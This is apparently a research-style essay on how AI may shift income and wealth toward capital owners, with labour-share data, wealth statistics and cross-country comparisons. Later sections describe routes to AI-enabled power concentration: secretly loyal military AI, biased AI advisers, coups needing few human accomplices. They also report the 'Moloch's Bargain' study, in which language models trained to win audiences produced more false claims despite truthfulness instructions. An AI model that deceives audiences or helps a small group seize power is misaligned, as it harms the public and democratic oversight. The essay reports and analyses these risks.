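Suppose the capital share is 40 per cent, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 40/60, or 0.67. AI then increases effective capital tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 1.5, ρ is 1/3 and the ratio rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.15, to 1.44. The capital share becomes 1.44 / 2.44, or 59 per cent. If σ is 0.7, ρ is −0.43, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the capital share drops to 20 per cent.

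| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After the rise, σ = 0.7 | 196 | 157 | 39 | 20% |
| After the rise, σ = 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 40% |
| After the rise, σ = 1.5 | 312 | 128 | 184 | 59% |

When σ is 0.7, owners have ten times as much capital but earn slightly less in total, because the return on each machine falls by more than 90 per cent. When σ is 1.5, their income more than quadruples. Workers' income at least doubles in every case, so wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls.

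This example treats AI as a larger supply of capital, but the weight *a* can also rise when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Suppose σ is 1, so that the capital share equals *a*, and automation raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.5. Workers then get 50 per cent of output instead of 60 per cent, so output has to grow by 20 per cent to keep their pay from falling. Automation that replaces many people but saves little money can therefore lower wages. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) add that automation can raise the return on wealth, which increases the incomes of people who already own a lot while wages at the bottom stagnate.

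### Which elasticity fits the evidence?

Evidence from past technology supports a value closer to 0.7 than to 1.5. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. For example, a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, but plentiful hammers make each pair of hands more valuable.

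The direction of invention supports the same conclusion. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that can do the same jobs. Making the robots 1 per cent more efficient is like adding ten robots, while doing the same for the workers is like adding one worker, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In reality, most innovations save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input.

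The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital had replaced labour fairly easily for centuries, and that the accumulation of wealth would therefore keep raising owners' share of income. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Past estimates of σ come from studies of machines that needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about how large σ will become once AI systems can do every part of a job without people.

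The split depends heavily on how much more AI people buy as it gets cheaper. Suppose a household spends $50 a month on services that AI can provide and $50 on care from people, and the price of the AI services then falls by 90 per cent. If the household buys four times as much of them, it spends $20 and has $80 left for care, which pushes up carers' pay. If it buys fifteen times as much, it spends $75 and has $25 left for care. Workers' share of income can rise in the first case even though AI has become far more productive.

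### Workers' share of American output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in American businesses outside farming at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, about half the 2.1 per cent rise in output per hour.

The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a table in the St Louis Fed's database, implies that the labour share fell by about 0.9 percentage points in that year. Nonfarm businesses produce about three quarters of America's GDP of just over $30 trillion, so the fall is worth roughly $200 billion a year. Revisions to the data can be nearly as large as this fall. Popular Information reported the bureau's original figure of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, but the revised index implies about 53.4 per cent.

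AI cannot have caused most of the long decline in the labour share, because most of it happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. US workers' share of national income was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Since a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour means that accumulating capital should raise the labour share, the earlier fall probably had causes other than capital accumulation, such as machines taking over tasks or companies gaining the power to charge more.

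The recent decline in the labour share is harder to explain. The data company Haver Analytics measures the share without taxes on production and imports. Its measure fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, but the further fall that many people expected from AI "hasn't happened yet". Those figures stop in early 2026, and the official share has fallen in both quarters since. However, the official measure counts tariffs as part of output, so the 2025 tariff increases could have lowered the share without giving owners anything.

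Productivity growth does not settle the question either. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle, but the new rate only matches the average since 1947, and the improvement began before companies had modern AI. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon also thinks the gains so far predate AI. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the benefits of rising productivity were increasingly going to business owners and investors, but this finding covers gains from any source, not only AI.

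### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

Comparing occupations gives a better test of what AI caused. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot, such as software development and customer service, with jobs it could affect less. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to the others since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly, and the change was mainly in the number of jobs rather than in pay.

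The researchers compared workers within the same companies, so a general slump at one employer cannot explain the result. But interest rates rose in the same period, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, which may also have reduced junior hiring in software. The result is consistent with AI replacing some beginners, but it doesn't establish how many.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Despite these early savings, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average rise or fall of more than 1 per cent.

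Both studies cover chatbots that helped people with parts of a job. AI agents can now complete long projects with little supervision, so an employer can more easily leave a vacancy unfilled. The Danish result is good evidence about 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to workers whose employers now use agents.

### Which companies keep the profit?

Suppose AI lowers the cost of preparing a tax return from $100 to $40. If many firms offer the service, competition pushes the price towards $40 and customers gain most of the $60. If only one firm has the AI system, it can charge $99 and keep nearly all the gain. The company that supplies the firm's AI model may then raise its own price to take part of the profit, and so may the chipmaker.

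Economists who expect customers to gain most can cite William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The falling price of AI models fits this pattern, since several companies sell similar models. Lower prices help everyone who buys the product, but people who have lost their jobs to AI still need an income to benefit.

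So far, profits have differed sharply between types of AI company. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earned $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025, up from $4.4 billion two years earlier, mostly because of demand for AI chips. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in the same period, despite having the most popular chatbot. A company that invents a product people value can still fail to make a profit if it has to pay a dominant supplier and compete with other developers for customers.

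We can learn little about AI from figures for the whole economy. Popular Information, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that American corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 per cent, in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of firm, including banks and oil companies.

Lower costs are not yet reaching customers in the American economy as a whole. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. Labour cost per unit rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the labour share fell by 1.6 per cent, so the average price of output must have risen by about 4 per cent. Tariffs and the cost of materials could explain why prices rose faster than labour costs, so this is not evidence that AI companies are overcharging. Competition could still make companies pass on the savings later, unless pricing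 agents learn to keep prices high.

### Who owns the companies?

The wealth figures below come mostly from the US Federal Reserve, which surveys families every three years and combines the results with quarterly totals for the whole economy. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the Federal Reserve forecasts how wealth has changed since the latest survey, so the newest figures are provisional.

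The richest 1 per cent of American households held 31.7 per cent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, up from 30.8 per cent a year earlier (FRED, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that this newer Fed figure is the highest since these records began in 1989, and that the bottom half holds 2.3 per cent. The rise may look different once the Fed adds its 2025 survey, in which it called wealth inequality "little changed" (Bureaucracy Times, *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree*, 2026).

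Financial wealth is more concentrated than wealth in general. The top 1 per cent owned 36.5 per cent of financial assets in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35.1 per cent a year earlier (FRED, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the same group owns more than half of American share wealth. The bottom half owned 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026 (FRED, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026).

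If AI added $1 trillion to the value of these shares and everyone held the same mix of companies, the bottom half of the roughly 134 million households in the United States would gain about $160 each on average. Households in the top 1 per cent would gain more than $370,000 each. The Fed counts most workplace pensions separately, so ordinary workers would gain somewhat more through their pension funds.

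Share ownership is also limited to part of the population. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, reports that 19.0 per cent of American families owned individual shares in 2025, fewer than in the previous survey. The typical holding among those families had risen by 83 per cent to $30,000. By Trammell and Patel's count, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, even through funds or retirement accounts.

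Rising share prices account for much of the recent growth in the largest fortunes. The richest 0.1 per cent had $25.1 trillion in early 2026, about $2.6 trillion more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Their shares and mutual funds rose in value by $2.0 trillion over the same period, nearly four fifths of the total increase, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Some of the rise in shareholdings may reflect new purchases.

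AI explains part of the rise in share prices, but nobody has measured how much. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) describes the rally as AI-driven and reports that shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) also credits government policy. The trend is also older than the AI boom. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that the top 0.1 per cent's wealth has more than doubled since 2019. ChatGPT did not exist for the first three years of that period.

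Share prices also reflect the profits investors expect AI companies to earn, and those profits may never come. If competition passes most of the gain to customers, profits will be lower than investors expected and part of the wealth held in these shares will disappear. Households hold a larger portion of their wealth in shares than at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, when it was about 27 per cent.

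The public may also miss the fastest growth, because many AI companies stay private for years. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. They gave Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, as an example of a company closed to ordinary savers. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose shares began trading in June 2026. But Musk became the world's first trillionaire when trading began, so the early owners had already collected much of the gain.

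### How large a gain is there to share?

Daron Acemoglu gave one of the lowest estimates of the total gain in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of American work tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He estimated that AI would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27 per cent, and their total costs by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

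The method is sound for small cost savings, but its inputs are out of date. They came from early studies of what chatbots could do and from experiments in which AI helped people write or answer customers. Agents can now carry out many tasks from start to finish. If companies used AI for a quarter of all tasks and saved the same amount on each, the gain would be 3.6 per cent. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster research, which could matter more than doing existing work more cheaply.

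It is too early to say that Acemoglu's result was wrong. Companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and American productivity growth has only returned to its long-run average. He also expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour, so even a small total gain can leave some workers worse off.

A large gain would make it easier to compensate workers who lose income. Suppose automation raises output from 100 to 120, while workers' income falls from 60 to 50 and owners' income rises from 40 to 70. If owners gave workers 15, workers would have 65 and owners 55, and both would be better off than before. As Korinek and Stiglitz point out, nobody can buy insurance against a future invention. A society therefore has to arrange this transfer itself, and the owners who would pay for it may have the influence to prevent it.

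### Could owners end up with nearly everything?

Trammell and Patel consider an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Labour would no longer limit production, so the share of income going to owners of capital would approach 100 per cent. They do not predict when this might happen.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is now 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

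However, people do not all own the same mix of assets. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their homes, and cheap houses are of little use for robot factories. The Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded shares is over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95, even before differences in saving and investment returns have compounded for decades.

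In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent, but disputes that the share will reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either capital would have to substitute perfectly for labour, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage, or capital would have to grow faster than labour forever. The return on capital usually falls as it accumulates, and savers stop adding to it once the return no longer covers replacing worn-out equipment and rewarding them for waiting.

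To see how this limit works, suppose that σ in the production function is 1.5, the capital share is 40 per cent and the capital stock is worth three times a year's output. Each dollar of capital then earns 13.3 cents a year. If 5 cents goes on replacing equipment and savers want another 4 cents, they keep investing until the return falls to 9 cents, when the capital stock is about 2.9 times its original size. The capital share stops rising at about 49 per cent, even though machines replace workers fairly easily.

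But this calculation assumes that technology doesn't improve. Because σ is above 1, the return in the example never falls below about 2.1 cents, however much capital people accumulate. If AI made each dollar of equipment a little over four times as productive, that minimum would rise above 9 cents. Savers would then always have a reason to invest more, and the capital share would approach 100 per cent, as Trammell and Patel expect.

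Albrecht's best reply is that rapid progress makes machines more productive but also makes last year's machines worth less. If equipment lost 30 per cent of its value each year instead of 5 per cent, a dollar of capital would have to earn 34 cents a year, and productivity would have to rise about sixteenfold to keep investment going forever. So the disagreement depends largely on whether AI raises the productivity of equipment faster than it shortens the equipment's useful life.

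These assumptions are easy to miss. In *Dos Capital*, a response to the debate, thezvi complains that people arguing about the economics of AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Albrecht's conclusion fits a period when some work still needs people, and Trammell and Patel's fits one when none does, so both could be right about different decades.

### Gaps between countries

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have plenty of workers who lack good equipment, so imported machines and know-how quickly make those workers more productive. Suppose a clothing company can hire workers for $2 an hour in one country and $20 in another. It has a strong reason to build its factory in the poorer country. If robots can do the same work for $1 an hour anywhere, the company no longer has that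 reason to build there.

Once capital replaces labour, each country's income depends mainly on how much capital its people own, a point Korinek and Stiglitz made in 2021 and Trammell and Patel develop. If people in one country own $300,000 each and people in another own $30,000, and both earn 10 per cent, their incomes are $30,000 and $3,000. If both save at the same rate, the ratio stays at ten to one.

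Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil. But natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's resources, the income would take a long time to close the gap.

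The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. It expected AI to help workers in roughly half of the affected jobs in rich countries and to reduce demand for workers in the rest. Low exposure protects poorer countries from sudden job losses, but it also limits what they can gain. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF working paper, estimated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

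The IMF divided jobs into those that AI helps and those that it threatens by judging which work would still need a person. Agents that complete whole tasks have made those judgements less reliable. Poorer countries that export office work, such as customer support, may face more competition from AI than one would expect from the averages, because their clients can replace a foreign supplier without dismissing anyone at home.

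Ownership of AI is more unequal than exposure to it. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Chinese state funding narrows this gap, but most countries have far less private investment and state funding.

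AI use is spreading more evenly than investment. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14 per cent in the rest of the world. These figures count a person who asks one question the same as a company that runs thousands of agents. They also cover a period when many services were free, so they don't show how much users gained or what they would be willing to pay.

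A country without AI companies can still benefit by buying cheap services from abroad. If a patient pays $1 for AI medical advice worth $20 to them, the patient gains $19 and the foreign owner receives at most $1. If the owner has no competitors and charges $15, the patient gains only $5, and most of the benefit leaves the country. Poorer countries therefore have a particular interest in whether several suppliers keep competing for their business.

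## Could early advantages become permanent?

A group that earns higher returns than everyone else owns a growing share of total wealth for as long as the difference lasts. Falling returns, new competitors, extravagant heirs, taxes and political unrest have usually ended this growth. AI could weaken several of these limits, because many depend on owners and governments needing other people's labour. So far, AI technology has kept spreading to rivals, and the AI industry's spending on American elections has had little visible success.

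### How a lead compounds

Suppose a group owns 10 per cent of all wealth and earns 10 per cent a year on it, while everyone else earns 5 per cent. Nobody spends any of their returns. Each year, the group's wealth grows relative to everyone else's by a factor of *g* = 1.10 / 1.05, or about 1.048. The rest start with nine times as much as the group, so after *t* years:

group's share = *g*^*t* / (*g*^*t* + 9)

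| Years | Group's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 40 | 42% |
| 47 | 50% |
| 60 | 64% |
| 100 | 92% |

Everyone else's wealth grows sevenfold in the first 40 years, so the group's rise doesn't make them poor. But they become less able to compete for things in limited supply, such as land and political influence. The result depends heavily on the gap in returns. If the group earned 6 per cent instead of 10, it would need about 230 years to own half of everything.

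Large investors sometimes earn higher returns than small ones. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns between 1980 and 2010. A large fund can hire better managers and invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

A growing share of wealth does not by itself make an advantage permanent. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful political influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it. By that standard, a group with 92 per cent of all wealth does not have a permanent hold on power if voters can still tax it.

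### What usually ends a winning run

Falling returns normally slow the growth of a group that keeps investing, but they would slow it less if AI and robots could do all the work. New companies also erode old fortunes. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that take customers from established ones, and their founders and early employees are often not from the richest families. AI may help such founders at first, because one person with AI agents can do work that used to require dozens of employees. Trammell and Patel expect the effect to reverse once AI systems can found and run companies themselves, since those systems will belong to people who are already rich.

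Spending can stop the group's share of wealth from growing. If the group in the example spent half of its returns, its wealth would grow by 5 per cent a year and its share would stay at 10 per cent. Inheritance has a similar effect on individual families. Over 30 years, a family earning 10 per cent roughly quadruples its wealth relative to families earning 5 per cent, so dividing the fortune among four children undoes the gain.

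Rich families can already use trusts to stop their heirs from spending an inheritance quickly. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use them, partly because AI systems may be easier to bind to a fixed policy than human trustees. Heirs would also have more reason to avoid overspending, because in an economy without wages, nobody who spent a fortune could earn it back. Charitable foundations might grow too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher than they are now.

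A tax that took half of the group's returns would also hold its share at 10 per cent, but owners can move their investments to avoid it. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries. One raises its tax, and the investor puts all new returns into the other. If returns are 5 per cent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after a little over eight years. If returns are 100 per cent, it has three times as much after one year. Factories that no longer need skilled workers could also move to almost any country. AI could therefore make taxes on capital harder to collect just as they become more important.

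### Why governments have needed their citizens

Political reaction has been another limit on inequality. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken this limit without anyone planning to seize power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want. This is partly because of people's deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Companies need workers, as well as customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

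If AI does more of the work that institutions need, they will depend less on people. Strikes and boycotts will also have less effect, because a strike doesn't hurt a company that can run without its workers, and a boycott by people with little money barely reduces its sales. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, such as selling addictive products, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that don't. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, even though each AI system had done what its operator asked.

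If AI companies paid nearly all taxes, a government could have less financial reason to invest in its citizens. Suppose a school programme costs $1 billion and will raise future tax receipts by $1.5 billion, because better-educated workers earn more. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for it. If AI companies paid nearly all taxes and the programme raised receipts by only $100 million, children would have to rely on the government's goodwill or their parents' votes to get that schooling. Kulveit and colleagues note that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

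Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and because they come from the population, a ruler who treats it badly risks losing their support. Automated forces would remove this risk, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of what happens when governments don't depend on taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and argue that their governments can ignore citizens as a result. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to serve the public. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many people there live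 comfortably but have little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would lose their income.

Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues. It already had strong democratic institutions when it discovered oil in 1969, which suggests that a country's institutions at the start of a boom affect what the money does to its politics. However, Norway still depends on its people for most of its work and all of its soldiers, so its example does not show that democracy would survive if the government needed people for neither.

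*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or a collapse in consumer spending long before companies and governments could manage without people. Disempowerment could become complete only if these reactions were weak or AI advanced too quickly for them to matter.

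### From wealth to political influence

Voters might use the government to correct an economy that no longer serves them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that rich companies can also use their money to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and that these changes can make the companies richer still. Government payments to people without work would help them, but would also make them dependent on the state, which would have less reason to fear them.

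In the American elections of November 2026, super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million to influence races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Most of the $79 million came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include two technology investors and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

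*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate in a New York primary, Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

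These results show that money could not make an unpopular industry popular. They are weaker evidence about money's influence on politicians, who may avoid angering a wealthy group even if its candidates often lose. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Lobbying over the details of a law also attracts much less public attention than an election.

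A dispute over air pollution in southern California shows how software can help a campaign outside elections. In June 2025, the regional air authority considered charging fees on new gas heaters, a plan it estimated would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The authority usually received fewer than ten comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one, and its board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns.

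Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about their emails. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign. State legislators asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

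The emails may not have decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But the case shows that a regulator may know little about who is writing to it. Language models could give every letter its own wording and personal story, which would make a false campaign harder to detect. They can also influence voters directly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Bai and colleagues in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences on disputed political issues.

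### A few people directing many AI workers

Large projects have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could let a small group run projects on this scale without having to persuade so many people that the work is worthwhile or at least acceptable.

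Replacing people with AI systems would remove a check on wrongdoing as well as a cost. Suppose a plan to rig an election needs 5,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work and the plan needed only 20 people, that chance would be about 98 per cent. Some developers want AI systems to refuse to help with such plans or to report them, and the 98 per cent figure assumes the systems would do neither.

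80,000 Hours describes three ways a small group might gain control. The group might seize power, for example with military AI systems secretly trained to obey it. It might become rich enough to influence or bypass governments. Or it might keep others from understanding what was happening, through biased AI advisers or a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress. These routes could reinforce each other, since wealth can buy influence and control of information can protect both.

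Small groups have taken over governments before, as when 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. They succeeded only because other soldiers did not intervene, and the new rulers still needed people to run the country. With AI workers and forces, a group might need much less cooperation during and after a coup. It could also hold power for longer than a human dictator, because AI systems that kept following a ruler's wishes would not die or retire.

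80,000 Hours considers this risk serious but far from certain. AI may never become persuasive or capable enough, and competing developers may remain about equally advanced. Would-be rulers may also hesitate to depend on AI systems that could turn against them. Some precautions could give power to the wrong people. For instance, closer government control of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official.

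### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country could also become dominant through growth alone. If all countries grow at the same rate, their shares of world output stay the same. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. This might happen once AI and robots could do all the work, because an economy could then use its output to build more of these workers, which would produce more output.

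The essay assumes that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. If *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant, output after *t* years is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Suppose country A starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else, trading as a single bloc, has 40 per cent. If *k* is 0.001, A initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the bloc at 4 per cent.

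| Year | A's output | Rest of the world's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Under this formula, A's output becomes infinite before the end of year 17, so actual growth would have to slow at some point. The argument depends only on output doubling at least every couple of years for long enough. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

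Trade also makes the argument's conditions harder to meet. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded together, the bloc with the other three quarters would outgrow it. A country therefore first needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States might then have to give up some imports, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, and accept lower output while it learned to replace them.

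Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. The leader has to invent things that other countries can copy. Those countries can hack computers, take apart imported robots or train their own models on the answers of a model they have paid to use. American AI companies would also earn more by working with factories abroad. For example, an AI system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

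In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter argued that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would know enough to leak them. On this view, even a small country with a long head start could outgrow the rest, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Research methods may be easier to keep secret this way, but a country has to sell or use its inventions to profit from them, which gives others something to copy.

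Members of a winning bloc might also fear becoming the next losers. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that if the bloc is a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Space could make a temporary lead last. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country produced 90 per cent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, and claimed the same share of resources in space, it could keep its lead even after other countries caught up technologically. This depends on whether others would accept the claims and whether the country could defend them.

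A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. A Forethought essay describes a company that controls all of the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, which was the essay's original estimate for the period just after AI could do all the work, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Competitors would probably have caught up by then. The author later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought.

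### When competition works against a group's own members

Even a group that wins may not get what its members want. A political party's supporters might prefer an honest campaign, but its managers may fear losing to a less honest opponent. If both parties use AI to win votes, each may run a campaign that its own supporters dislike.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competition changes AI models. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, simulated people with 20 different personalities compared two messages, explained their thoughts and chose one. They then trained the models to write more like the winning messages and to predict what the audience would think. They told the models to stay truthful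 throughout.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and the share of messages that another model judged to contain false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
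| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made the models more successful in every case and less truthful in five of the six. In one sales pitch, a model invented a silicone case for a watch, and in one post it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation from Qwen on social media, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. That is still a small share, but it would mean about 31,000 more false posts per million. Llama's posts became more accurate, so competition does not always reward falsehood.

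El and Zou also made two versions of Llama, trained with slightly different methods, compete with each other in the election task. The better version won only 51.6 per cent of the contests, so most of the advantage that training gave over an untrained opponent had disappeared. Yet both versions spread disinformation in 6.4 per cent of their messages, up from 5.1 per cent before training. If both parties trained their models this way, neither would gain many votes, and voters would hear more falsehoods from both.

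The audiences in these contests were simulated with GPT-4o-mini, an old model, though real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. The results for elections and social media were not tested with real people. A larger model might persuade people without lying, or lie in ways that are harder to detect.

The same pressure could apply to more important decisions. A company's owners might all prefer to keep people in charge, but replace them with AI because a competitor has done so. A government might hand military decisions to AI for the same reason. The AI systems would help each group compete, but the people in it would lose control they wanted to keep.

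### Rivals, imitators and voters

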